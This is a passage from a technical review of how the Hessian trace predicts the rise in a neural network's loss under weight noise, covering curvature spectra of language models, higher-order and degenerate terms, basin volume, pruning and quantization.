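| What the script squares | Trace | Predicted rise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of each token's loss | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| Gradient of the sequence's total loss | 1,024,000 | 0.51 |
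| Gradient of the sequence's average loss | 0.98 | 0.0000005 |

The middle row correctly predicts the rise in the loss of a whole sequence, and dividing it by 1,024 gives the rise per token. The last row is 1,024 times too small, so the two sequence versions differ by a factor of about a million.

Dividing or multiplying by the length is only approximately right when the gradients come from observed tokens. If a model underestimates a topic's vocabulary throughout a document, many of the token gradients point in similar directions, and the square of their sum is larger than the sum of their squares. If each next token is instead sampled from the model after the real context, the cross-terms average to zero and the correction by length is exact.

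### Curvature between layers

Many methods that need more than the diagonal treat the Hessian as block-diagonal, keeping the curvature within each layer and setting everything between layers to zero. Granziol and Juarev tested this approximation on Qwen-0.6B, a 28-layer language model, using Wikipedia text. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, then repeated the product for each layer with the vector set to zero outside that layer, and compared the two results on that layer's weights. If the Hessian were block-diagonal, the results would be identical. The relative error was 0.94 on average, and the cosine similarity was 0.31.

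Squaring these figures gives a rough idea of where the curvature lies. About 90 per cent of the squared length of the full product came from other layers and about 10 per cent from the layer itself. An even spread over 28 layers would give each layer's own block about 4 per cent, so the entries within a layer are larger on average than the others, but there are far fewer of them.

On a code model with 1.3 billion weights that they had fine-tuned, the mean relative error was 1.21 and the cosine similarity was close to zero. This result is harder to interpret because, with a random vector, the contributions from different layers should be uncorrelated on average, which keeps the relative error near or below 1 and the cosine above zero. The differences were also about twenty times smaller in absolute terms than on Qwen, so numerical noise may explain part of the disagreement.

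None of this affects the average rise in loss under independent noise, which depends only on the diagonal, and the diagonal lies inside the blocks. An experimenter can measure the trace one layer at a time by adding noise to each layer separately and summing the results. If the average rises, taken over enough draws to remove the scatter, don't sum to the average rise from adding noise to all layers at once, the noise is too large for the quadratic prediction.

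The scatter between draws depends on the entries outside the blocks, because its curvature part is proportional to the square root of tr(H²), the sum of the squares of all the entries of H. With only 10 per cent of that sum inside the blocks, a block-diagonal estimate of the curvature part would be about a third of the true value.

The failure matters most when the changes to different layers are correlated. Suppose that changing any one of 28 layers alone raises the loss by 0.01 nats, so the separate increases sum to 0.28. If each of the 378 pairs of layers also adds a positive cross-term of 0.001 nats, the true total is 0.66. The cross-terms average out when the changes are independent noise, but they may not when a method chooses the changes deliberately. Granziol and Juarev point out that GPTQ, a widely used method for rounding weights, works on small blocks separately and ignores the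 interactions between them.

### Measuring the spectrum

The spectrum shows how the average rise given by the trace is divided among directions. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature is the standard way to estimate the spectrum. It starts with a random vector of length one, multiplies it by H, removes the part of the result that lies along the starting vector, and rescales what is left to length one. It then does the same with each new vector, removing the parts along all earlier vectors, for m steps in total. The numbers computed along the way form a small m × m matrix. Its eigenvalues approximate those of H, and each has a weight that estimates the share of H's spectrum it represents. The first entry of the small matrix, multiplied by the number of weights in the network, is Hutchinson's estimate of the trace from that one probe.

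As a rule of thumb, m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026, *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*). The spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model was computed with ten steps, which resolve eigenvalues only down to about a hundredth of the largest.

Researchers had computed all the eigenvalues of very small networks, but the first curvature spectra of large networks were for image classifiers. By 2018 and 2019, Papyan and others were applying the Lanczos method to classifiers with millions of weights. They found a bulk of small eigenvalues and a few large ones separate from them, about one per class, so a classifier with ten classes would have around ten directions of high curvature.

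Meterez and colleagues looked for similar structure in a language model, as part of a study of whether a quadratic approximation can predict training. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 3 billion tokens of web text, using the Adam optimiser and batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024. The model had 150 million weights, or 168 million including the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. Its vocabulary had only 8,192 tokens. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the conversion layers would have held 40 per cent of the weights, a higher share than is realistic for larger models.

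They ran 1,200 Lanczos steps for each matrix, computing every product over 10 million tokens. Rounding errors build up and spoil the results after about 100 steps, so they stored every vector and repeatedly removed its overlap with the others. This took around 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs. One random probe was enough, and using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million made no significant difference.

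Storing the vectors in a 16-bit format reduced the accuracy, although Granziol and Juarev had found a 16-bit format adequate for a model of similar size. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since the formats may have differed and the very deep runs also had to resolve much smaller eigenvalues.

### The spectrum of a language model

At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum split into a head and a tail at around the 8,192nd eigenvalue, where 8,192 is the vocabulary size. The head's steep directions lay mostly in the unembedding layer, the final layer that turns the network's internal state into one logit per token. This resembles the vision result, with tokens in place of classes. At a batch size of 1,024, the link to the unembedding layer disappeared, which Meterez and colleagues attribute to how Adam rescales the weights in large-batch training.

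The tail followed a power law, with the eigenvalue of rank i roughly proportional to 1/i^α. The exponent α was about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and about 0.65 for the Hessian. It hardly depended on the batch size or on whether the matrix was rescaled by Adam's running gradient sizes. The directions in the tail were spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each. The spectra changed little over the second half of training.

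The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues. After Adam's rescaling, they were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and much larger at 1,024. The most extreme were almost entirely in the layers that feed the units of each feed-forward block. Meterez and colleagues suggest that they come from units that almost never switch on, because these units have gradients near zero and Adam's rescaling divides by the size of the gradients. If so, the most extreme negative eigenvalues result from the optimiser's rescaling and would not matter for noise of equal size on every weight.

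Their unrescaled matrices also differ from the plain Hessian because they include the factors that set each layer's learning rate. The factor was 1/1,024 for the intermediate layers. The trace of such a matrix predicts the effect of noise whose variance in each layer is proportional to that layer's factor. If every weight received equal noise, the intermediate layers would count for more, and the unembedding layer might account for a smaller share of the predicted effect.

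The fitted exponents can be used to estimate how much the smallest eigenvalues contribute to the trace, though the paper does not report this estimate. If α were 1.5, eigenvalues beyond rank 10 million would supply about 2 per cent of the sum of the tail. At 0.96 they would supply a third, because each tenfold range of ranks contributes about as much as the one before, and at 0.65 they would supply about two thirds. These estimates assume that the power law continues to the last of the 168 million eigenvalues, but the measured curves matched closely only for ranks from about 100,000 to 10 million.

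If the assumption holds, the curvature along a few thousand steep directions can't approximate the trace, because much of the average rise comes from millions of directions that are each nearly flat. Random probes avoid this problem because they estimate the sum of all the eigenvalues without computing each one. For a pure power law with α = 0.96 over 168 million eigenvalues, the effective number of directions is about 480, so one Gaussian probe would be within about 6 per cent of the trace two times out of three.

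The Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix also differ most in the tails of their spectra in these measurements. Their largest eigenvalues always agreed for matrices without Adam's rescaling, but their tails decay at different rates. Agreement among the largest eigenvalues is therefore weak evidence that tr(G) is close to tr(H), and it is safer to estimate both traces directly.

Curvature is concentrated in different parts of other networks. Sun gives the average diagonal entry of F for each part of RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Multiplying each average by the number of weights in that part gives the part's contribution to the trace. The first three quarters of the transformer layers contribute about 98 per cent of the trace, and the final classifier, which chooses between only three labels, contributes about half a per cent. The token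 embeddings make up almost a third of the weights but contribute less than 1 per cent, because most of their entries belong to tokens that never appeared in the data. In a ResNet-50 image network with a new, untrained classifier for 100 classes, the classifier has only about 1 per cent of the weights but contributes about 40 per cent of the trace by the same calculation.

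## How large the noise can be before the prediction fails

The formula ½σ² tr(H) gives a prediction for any σ, but the prediction can be wildly wrong when σ is large. How large σ can be before the formula fails depends on how the curvature changes around the trained weights. In some studies of real networks, the quadratic approximation breaks down almost at once, and in others it holds over long distances. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers moved the weights in different directions.

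### The fourth-order term

The Taylor expansion continues with third and fourth derivatives. Reversing the noise reverses the sign of the third-order term, so it averages to zero, like the gradient term. The fourth-order term is 1/24 of the sum of Lᵢⱼₖₗδᵢδⱼδₖδₗ over all choices of weights i, j, k and l, where Lᵢⱼₖₗ is the fourth derivative with respect to those weights. For independent Gaussian noise, a product of four δs averages to zero unless its indices match in pairs. Four indices can pair up in three ways, and each pairing contributes σ⁴ times the same sum of derivatives. Since 3/24 = 1/8,

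average rise ≈ ½σ² tr(H) + (σ⁴/8) Q, where Q = Σᵢⱼ ∂⁴L/∂wᵢ²∂wⱼ²

For the earlier single-weight loss ½w² + 100w⁴, Q is 2,400 and the extra term is 300σ⁴. This is 6 per cent of the quadratic term at σ = 0.01 and six times it at σ = 0.1, which explains the earlier trace estimates of 1.06 and 7. Unlike the quadratic term, the extra term depends on the shape of the noise distribution as well as its variance. Uniform noise has thinner tails than Gaussian noise of the same variance, so it would add 180σ⁴ here instead of 300σ⁴.

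Q measures how the trace changes around the trained weights. For a smooth loss, the derivative of the average loss with respect to σ² is exactly half the average trace at the noisy weights. An experimenter can therefore check a prediction by estimating the trace again on a few noisy copies of the network. In the single-weight example, the trace is 1 at the minimum, but at the noisy weights it averages 1.12 for σ = 0.01 and 13 for σ = 0.1.

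The extra term can have either sign. In the one-logit model, the fourth derivative of the loss is p(1 − p)(1 − 6p + 6p²). At p = 0.9 it is 0.041, which adds 0.0003 nats at σ = 0.5 and explains why the prediction was 3 per cent too low there. At p = 0.7 it is −0.055, so the true rise is slightly below the prediction. The sign changes at p ≈ 0.79. The curvature p(1 − p) peaks at p = 0.5, so noise tends to move a confident prediction towards higher curvature and an uncertain one towards lower curvature.

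The fourth-order term reaches a tenth of the quadratic term when σ² = 0.4 tr(H)/Q, which gives σ = 0.013 in the single-weight example. You can find Q without computing fourth derivatives by measuring the average rise at two noise scales, R₁ at σ and R₂ at 2σ. The difference R₂ − 4R₁ cancels the quadratic term and leaves 1.5σ⁴Q, and (16R₁ − R₂)/(6σ²) cancels the fourth-order term and leaves tr(H).

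### Measuring the slope

On a plot of log rise against log σ, a purely quadratic rise is a straight line with slope 2. If the fourth-order term is r times the quadratic one, the slope is 2 + 2r/(1 + r). A rise 10 per cent above the prediction gives a slope of 2.18, and one 10 per cent below gives 1.78. Measuring the rise at two values of σ a factor of two apart, with an independent error of 3 per cent in each measurement, gives the slope to within about 0.06. Rescaling the same noise vectors for every σ makes the comparison more precise because most of the scatter between draws cancels.

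The slope has to be correct and the rise divided by σ² has to match ½ tr(H), because a prediction from the wrong matrix has the correct slope but the wrong height.

### A sharp well inside a flat one

Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, trained three image classifiers (VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet121) by gradient descent until the training loss stopped or nearly stopped falling. They plotted the loss along a straight line through the weights in the gradient direction. In all three networks, the loss near the minimum was convex but grew more slowly than a quadratic. Over a longer stretch of the line, VGG11's loss had a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one.

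The gradient direction does not represent weight noise well, because at this stage gradient descent bounces between steep walls and the gradient tends to point from one wall towards the other. But Ma and colleagues found the same two wells in VGG11 along a random direction. They conclude that the Taylor expansion still holds at the minimum, but only within a very small radius.

They trace the pattern partly to training data of uneven size, using a toy network in which three ReLU units share a single weight w. A data point x has a loss of x²w² while |w| is below 1/x, and a loss of exactly 1 beyond that. Large values of x therefore make narrow, steep wells, and small values make wide, shallow ones. Suppose there are 1,000 data points, of which 999 have x = 1 and one has x = 1,000. The curvature at w = 0 is then about 2,002, and Gaussian noise on w has the following effect:

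| σ | Predicted rise | True average rise | Slope at this σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.011 | 1.8 |

The single large data point supplies 99.9 per cent of the trace but can add at most 0.001 to the average loss. Once the noise is large enough to push w out of the sharp well, the other 999 points determine the rise in loss. At σ = 0.1 the slope is almost 2 again, but the rise is about a thousandth of the prediction. An experimenter who tested only this noise level would probably blame the trace estimate, even though that estimate is correct.

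Every derivative above the second is zero at w = 0 here, so Q is zero and the fourth-order term can't be used to detect the failure. A reliable test has to include noise sizes small enough to recover the measured trace. It also helps to check whether a few examples supply most of the trace, because their wells may be narrow.

### Fluctuations that only look quadratic

Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023), in *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, found a case where the usual signs of a quadratic loss are misleading. They trained a network with 883 weights to sort 300 random points into three randomly assigned classes, until the training loss was almost zero. They then continued gradient descent, adding Gaussian noise at each step, with a temperature T setting the strength of the noise. The weights settled into a cloud around the minimum, and a higher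 temperature gave a larger cloud.

For a quadratic loss, theory predicts that each curved direction adds exactly ½T to the average loss, however steep it is, because the weights move further along shallower directions. The mean and standard deviation of the loss should both be proportional to T, and the loss should follow a gamma distribution. Jules and colleagues observed all of this, with an effective number of curved directions between about 20 and 60.

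The Hessian's eigenvalues, however, grew in proportion to T when measured at 1,000 random points in the cloud, whereas a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere. The loss's autocorrelation time also changed by four orders of magnitude across temperatures, and it would have stayed constant for a quadratic loss.

The shape of the cross-entropy loss explains both findings. When the network classifies an example correctly and confidently, the loss is close to an exponential, Be^(aθ), where θ is the combination of weights that moves the decision boundary towards the example. The second derivative of this exponential is a² times the loss, so a cloud of weights at ten times the temperature reaches places with ten times the loss and ten times the curvature. Fluctuations in the loss alone would not reveal this change in curvature.

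When Jules and colleagues let the weights drift at random from the minimum, with no gradient to pull them back, the loss barely changed up to a certain distance and then rose by orders of magnitude over a short further distance. The exponential wall predicts this. If noise shifts aθ by a random amount with standard deviation s, the average rise is the example's starting loss times (e^(s²/2) − 1), while the quadratic approximation predicts the starting loss times s²/2. The quadratic prediction is about 6 per cent too low at s = 0.5 and 23 per cent too low at s = 1. At s = 3, the average rise is about 20 times the quadratic prediction.

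Here s is the typical shift in the gap between two logits, measurable with forward passes. For a classifier that is confident and right almost everywhere, the quadratic approximation fails when this gap shifts by around one unit. The exponential approximation does not apply to the many tokens a language model is uncertain about. Jules and colleagues limit their conclusions to a small network fitted to random data.

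In this network the loss grew faster than quadratically, but in Ma and colleagues' classifiers it grew more slowly. The loss from a single softmax output can do both. If the network is confident and right, the loss grows roughly exponentially at first as the logit moves the wrong way, then nearly linearly once the network is clearly wrong. The same network's loss can therefore exceed the quadratic prediction at one noise size and fall below it at a larger one.

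### Expansions along the training path

The best evidence for a wide quadratic range comes from the 150-million-weight language model of Meterez and colleagues, whose spectrum the previous section described. They saved the weights after every tenth of training, then trained from each saved point for another tenth of the run on an approximation of the loss, with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule. One approximation replaced the network with its linear expansion around the saved weights but kept the exact softmax and cross-entropy. The other also replaced the cross-entropy with its quadratic expansion, which gives a quadratic loss with curvature G.

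They then put the resulting weights into the real network and measured its loss on held-out text. The table shows how long the fall in loss stayed within 10 per cent of the fall in ordinary training, for a batch size of 64. The durations are percentages of the whole run, and the maximum possible is 10 per cent.

| Starting point in training | Linear network, exact softmax | Fully quadratic loss |
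|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 8.4 |

Early in training, the linear network and the fully quadratic loss both failed almost immediately, so the network was far from linear over those steps. In the middle of the run, the linear network stayed accurate longer than the fully quadratic loss, which suggests that the changing curvature of softmax caused the quadratic prediction to fail before the network's nonlinearity did. Near the end, both stayed accurate for most of the window. The learning rate fell for most of the run, so the weights probably moved less in the late windows.

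Random noise barely moves the weights along any one direction, while training moves them far along a few directions. A quadratic approximation could therefore work well for one and fail for the other.

The experiment showed that training on the quadratic approximation led to weights about as good as those from ordinary training. That could happen even if the approximate loss were off by a constant factor, so the experiment also did not test whether the formula gives accurate values for the loss. The approximation used G, so it left out the residual term, which contributes to the average rise in loss under noise.

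### Negative curvature during training

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the part of the Hessian that G omits in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* They widely found a negative lowest eigenvalue across more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. The conference abstract by Cai and colleagues reports the same result for models of up to 1.7 billion weights. After the first phase of training, the most negative eigenvalue was typically less than a tenth the size of the most positive one.

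Even a small negative eigenvalue makes the quadratic model of training diverge. At learning rate η, each gradient step multiplies the distance from the stationary point along a direction with curvature −λ by 1 + ηλ. A smaller learning rate only slows this growth. Real training stays stable because the true loss stops curving downward as the weights move.

Weight noise changes the weights once, whereas training takes thousands of steps, so a few directions of negative curvature matter much less for noise. Suppose the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 100, its lowest is −10 and its trace is 1000. At σ = 0.01, the direction with the lowest eigenvalue reduces the average loss by 0.0005 nats, while the total increase over all directions is 0.05 nats. Cai and colleagues measured only the extreme eigenvalues, after rescaling by the optimiser and adding weight decay, so their results don't determine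 the sign of the trace.

When the curvature is negative, the quadratic prediction can have the wrong sign at larger σ. For a direction with loss −½w² + w⁴, noise lowers the average loss when σ is below 0.41 and raises it when σ is larger. The quadratic prediction is negative for every σ and, as σ grows, eventually falls below the loss's minimum.

Cai and colleagues also found a bias in the usual way of measuring negative curvature. On average, the lowest eigenvalue from a single batch is lower than the lowest eigenvalue for the whole data set. The directions of lowest curvature from ten separate batches were nearly perpendicular to one another, while the directions of highest curvature agreed closely. They therefore used a fresh batch at every step of the estimate. The trace has no such bias because it is a sum of second derivatives, so its average over batches matches its value for the whole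 data set.

### Directions with no curvature

A direction with zero curvature can still add to the loss when combined with another. Take the loss L = x²y² with both weights at zero. Every second derivative is zero there, so the predicted rise from the Hessian is zero. But the average of x²y² under independent noise is σ² × σ² = σ⁴. The fourth-order formula also gives σ⁴, because the mixed derivative is 4 and appears twice in Q, making Q equal to 8. The slope on the log-log plot is 4.

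At x = 0.1 and y = 0, the loss is still zero, but the curvature along y is 0.02, so the predicted rise is 0.01σ². The true average rise is 0.01σ² + σ⁴. The prediction is 1 per cent too low at σ = 0.01, but the true rise is twice the prediction at σ = 0.1 and 101 times the prediction at σ = 1. The distance from the degenerate point, here 0.1, determines how large σ can be before the quadratic prediction fails.

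Many such pairs could matter in a large network. If a network with a trace of 1000 had a million of them at their degenerate points, then at noise of σ = 0.01 the trace would contribute 0.05 nats and the pairs 0.01. The two contributions would be equal at σ = 0.022, and above that the directions with no curvature would account for most of the rise.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies models with many degenerate directions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted one of its central quantities to a single trained network. They consider the volume V(c) of the region around a minimum where the loss is less than c above its lowest value. As c shrinks,

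V(c) ≈ constant × c^λ × (log 1/c)^(m−1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient and m is a whole number, usually 1 in simple examples. If every one of d directions is curved, λ is d/2. For the bowl x² + y², the region is a disc of area πc, so λ = 1. For x²y⁴, λ is only ¼. For x²y², λ is ½ and m is 2. Within the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, about 5.6 per cent of the area has x²y² below 0.0001, compared with 0.008 per cent for the bowl. Each time c halves, specifying a point inside the region takes about λ more bits.

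Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling weights around the trained ones and dividing the average rise in loss by the temperature. They sample from a distribution like the one Jules and colleagues used, with an added pull towards the trained weights and a temperature of log n/n, where n is the number of examples. They tested the estimate on linear networks of up to 100 million weights, for which theory gives the true λ, and found it accurate. The same calculation gives a λ of roughly 10 to 30 for the 883-weight network that Jules and colleagues studied, far below d/2, which is about 440.

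The learning coefficient λ cannot replace the Hessian trace for predicting the effect of noise. In a quadratic bowl, each direction adds the same amount to λ whatever its curvature, because the sampled weights spread further along shallow directions. A two-weight bowl has λ = 1 whether its curvatures are 100 and 1 or 1 and 1, but independent noise of σ = 0.1 on each weight raises the loss on average by 0.505 nats in the first case and 0.01 nats in the second.

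### Whether singularities matter at realistic scales

The volume law describes the limit of tiny tolerances, or equivalently of unlimited data. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that networks of any realistic size are far from this limit. Its example is a network with 128 tanh units and 256 weights that learns to output zero for every input. The network does this whenever its 128 output weights are zero, whatever the other 128 weights are, and the theoretical coefficient is 64.

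This network's loss is a sum of contributions from increasingly complicated functions, and these contributions shrink almost exponentially. A contribution affects the measurement only if there are enough data to detect it, so the measured coefficient grows roughly as the square of log n and stays far below 64 at ordinary data sizes. It would reach 64 only with an extremely large amount of data.

The criticism is about what the estimate means, and the post accepts that it is a useful measurement at a finite scale. The Hessian would do no better in this example. The network is a sum of 128 products like the xy above. If the loss is the average squared output and the inputs have variance 1, every second derivative of the loss is zero when all 256 weights are zero. The quadratic prediction is therefore zero, but small noise raises the loss by 128σ⁴ on average.

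*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimated coefficient with how far the Pythia language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion weights, could be compressed. For a given permitted rise in loss, models with larger estimates generally tolerated less compression. When the models were compressed by rounding their weights, the number of bits needed was linear in the estimate over much of training. This supports the estimate as a measure of complexity in large models, but it does not settle whether singularities are responsible, because nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer.

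Urdshals and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that the extra length of a code built from the model grows as λ log n. In their formula, curvature affects only a term that stays bounded as n grows, so they argue that degeneracy matters more than curvature. This is true in the limit of large n, but for noise of a fixed size the curvature still determines the rise in nats, which can't be calculated from λ alone.

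### What random directions can measure

The volume of a low-loss region is harder to measure than the average rise in loss under noise. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the volume of the region around a trained network where its predictions stay nearly the same. They follow straight lines out from the trained weights and stop where the KL divergence from the original predictions exceeds a cutoff. The volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance to that boundary in a random direction and n is the number of weights. Because n is so large, small differences in r between directions become huge differences in rⁿ, which makes the average hard to estimate. Weighting the volume by the distribution from which training draws its starting weights gives the probability that a random draw lands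 in the region. For a Pythia model with 31 million weights and a cutoff of 0.01 nats, the estimate was about one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

Averaging rⁿ over random directions, where r is the distance to the boundary and n is the number of dimensions, gives far too small a volume in practice. In a large quadratic bowl, nearly every random direction has a curvature close to the average eigenvalue, so r² is close to the harmonic mean of the bowl's squared widths. The volume depends on their geometric mean, which is larger. Suppose a bowl has a million dimensions, half with curvature 1 and half with curvature 0.01. The average curvature is 0.505 and the geometric mean is 0.1, so a typical sample underestimates the volume by a factor of 5.05 to the power of 500,000, or about 350,000 orders of magnitude. The average is unbiased in principle because extremely rare directions have enormous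 values of rⁿ, but no feasible number of samples would include one.

According to *Hessian and Basin volume*, estimates of basin volume from random directions track the trace of the Hessian, while the volume itself depends on the determinant, the product of the eigenvalues. The predicted effect of noise depends on the trace. A single zero eigenvalue makes the volume of the quadratic bowl infinite but adds nothing to the trace, so the noise prediction still works.

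Scherlis and Belrose reduce the underestimate by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the oversampling. They identify these directions using the diagonal of the Hessian or Adam's running average of squared gradients. Errors are much more likely to make the estimate too small than too large, so they treat the largest estimate as the best. On a network with 4,810 weights, the diagonal methods gave much larger estimates than the plain average, while the full Hessian did surprisingly poorly.

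They also varied the cutoff, which tests how the KL divergence grows with distance in random directions. If it grows with the square of the distance, r is proportional to the square root of the cutoff, and the log of the volume has a slope of n/2 against the log of the cutoff. If it grows with the fourth power, the slope is n/4. The slope was consistent with n/2 for Pythia, and also for an image classifier with 3.4 million weights at cutoffs from 0.00001 to 0.01 nats, which correspond to a 32-fold range of σ.

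This is more direct evidence about weight noise than the experiments along the training path, and it came from held-out data. It covers only the KL divergence, so the residual term could still make the loss depart from the quadratic prediction. The slope of n/2 also does not rule out degenerate directions, because almost any random direction includes some movement along steep directions, whose effect outweighs that of the flat ones at small distances. However, if the flat directions had added much at fourth order, the slope would have fallen below n/2, and it did not do so noticeably up to 0.01 nats in these two networks.

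## Tests on pruned and rounded weights

Pruning and rounding change each weight by an amount known in advance. The Taylor expansion holds for any small step δ, so it applies to these changes too. But the gradient term gᵀδ and the contributions from the Hessian's off-diagonal entries, which average to zero in the noise formula, may not cancel here.

### Deleting weights

Deleting weight i changes it by −wᵢ and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the expansion predicts a change in loss of −gᵢwᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ². In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla keep only the second term, which they call the weight's saliency. A weight of 0.1 with curvature 100 has a saliency of 0.5, four times that of a weight of 0.5 with curvature 1, so deleting the smallest weights first can be a mistake.

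The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, so the gradient is zero. It also assumes that deleting several weights raises the loss by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone, so the off-diagonal entries don't matter, and that the loss is close to quadratic over the distance each weight moves.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a network with 2,578 weights, trained on about 9,300 handwritten and printed digits. They deleted weights in order of saliency and compared the measured error with the sum of the saliencies. The measured and predicted errors agreed well for the first 800 deletions, about 30 per cent of the weights. After that the measured error rose above the prediction, because the higher-order terms and the interactions between deleted weights both grew. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights with almost no change in the error on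 training and test data.

Removing an entire layer from a larger network multiplied the training error by 10 but raised the test error by only 50 per cent. A saliency computed from training data predicts only the change in training error.

The turned bowl from earlier shows how ignoring interactions between weights can make the predicted rise in loss too low or too high. If its minimum is at a = 0.1, b = 0.1, each weight has a saliency of about 0.25 nats, and the predicted rise from deleting both is 0.505 nats. The true rise is 1.0 nats, because the two deletions together follow the steep direction. If the minimum is at a = 0.1, b = −0.1, the prediction is the same but the true rise is 0.01 nats.

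Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they tried. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full inverse Hessian and adjusts the remaining weights whenever it deletes one. The predicted rise from deleting weight i becomes

wᵢ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)

In the bowl with its minimum at 0.1 and 0.1, the method deletes a and increases b by 0.098, which raises the loss by 0.0099 nats. Deleting a alone would raise it by 0.25. On three benchmark problems, Hassibi and Stork cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without retraining or losing accuracy. The inverse Hessian of a modern network is far too large to store, so later methods compute it in small blocks.

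### Gradients, small steps and fine-tuning

Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, questioned the assumption that training has reached a minimum. Engineers often stop training early, and after the first deletions the network is no longer at a minimum anyway. They compared choosing which weights to delete by size, by the curvature term alone (as in Optimal Brain Damage), by the gradient term alone, and by both terms together. They used the diagonal of the Gauss–Newton matrix for the curvature.

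The tests covered three pruned networks, the smallest of which lost 98.85 per cent of its weights. The pruning took up to 140 steps, with new estimates at each step and no retraining in between. The table gives the rise in training loss, averaged over five random seeds, at the best setting of a penalty on large steps.

| Network | Size | Curvature | Gradient | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
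| VGG11, small photographs | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ResNet18, small photographs | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

For the two photograph classifiers, the last two columns differ by less than the scatter between seeds, so the gradient did about as well without the curvature. Taking many small steps mattered more. When the researchers deleted all the weights in one step by the curvature criterion, with no penalty, the loss diverged for every seed.

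Fresh gradients may help because they contain the interaction between weights that a diagonal Hessian leaves out. At the bowl's minimum the slope is zero, so deleting a raises the loss by 0.2525 nats through the curvature alone. The slope along b is then −4.95, and deleting b adds 0.495 nats through this slope and another 0.2525 through the curvature. The total is 1.0 nats, which is the true increase.

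Laurent and colleagues then fine-tuned the pruned networks, training them again with the deleted weights fixed at zero. The rise in loss just after pruning had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the final validation error for the fully connected network, but only 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for ResNet18. For these two, one pass through the training data removed the difference in loss between pruning by size and pruning by both terms. The expansion describes the network before retraining and poorly predicts what retraining can recover.

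### Rounding as noise

Rounding, or quantization, replaces each weight with the nearest point on a grid. If the grid points are Δ apart, the error lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. When the weights spread smoothly over many grid points, every error in that range is about equally likely, and the variance is Δ²/12. Putting this variance into the noise formula gives

average rise ≈ (Δ²/24) tr(H)

Each bit removed roughly doubles Δ, so it multiplies the predicted rise by four. Take a network with a trace of 1000 whose weights run from −0.25 to 0.25:

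| Bits per weight | Δ | Predicted rise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0020 | 0.00016 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 1.2 |

The last steps multiply the rise by more than four because b bits give 2ᵇ − 1 gaps between grid points, so going from 4 bits to 3 cuts the number of gaps from 15 to 7, which is less than half.

The noise model fails on coarse grids. Once Δ is larger than most of the weights, many of them round to zero. The error for those weights is −w, as in pruning, so rounding shrinks them all instead of moving them up and down at random. A few large outliers make this worse by increasing Δ for all the weights that share the grid. Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, found that 4-bit rounding set up to 65 per cent of the weights to zero in some weight matrices in the early layers of language models.

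Rounding errors also stop being small at low precision. *WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a language model with a billion weights, the rounding error was 16 per cent as long as the weight vector at 4 bits and 70 per cent as long at 1 bit. Its squared length grew about 19-fold, whereas the rule that it quadruples with each bit removed gives 64-fold growth. These measurements were made while training the model to work at low precision, so the figures may differ for a model rounded after training.

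The formula can also fail on a fine grid, because nearest rounding gives each weight one fixed error, with no random draws to average over. If these errors line up with the gradient or with a direction of high curvature, the loss can rise much more than predicted. Methods such as GPTQ limit the rise by adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, much as Optimal Brain Surgeon does for deletions.

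Stochastic rounding gives each weight a random error with mean zero. A weight three tenths of the way from one grid point to the next rounds up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. For weights spread evenly between grid points a distance Δ apart, the error variance averages Δ²/6. This is twice the mean squared error of nearest rounding, so the predicted rise in loss is also twice as large. Using the actual errors in an 8-billion-weight model, Lu and Ni predicted a factor of 2.28 and measured 2.25. The factor probably exceeds two because many weights lie near zero, where nearest rounding makes a small error.

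### Choosing bits for each layer

Engineers often want to give sensitive layers more bits than the rest. *FIT* (Zandonati, Pol and colleagues, 2022) scores a choice of bit widths by multiplying the trace of F_emp for each layer by that layer's Δ² and summing over layers. This is the noise formula applied layer by layer, with F_emp in place of H and without the factor of 1/24. The score includes a similar term for the network's intermediate values, which low-precision hardware also rounds.

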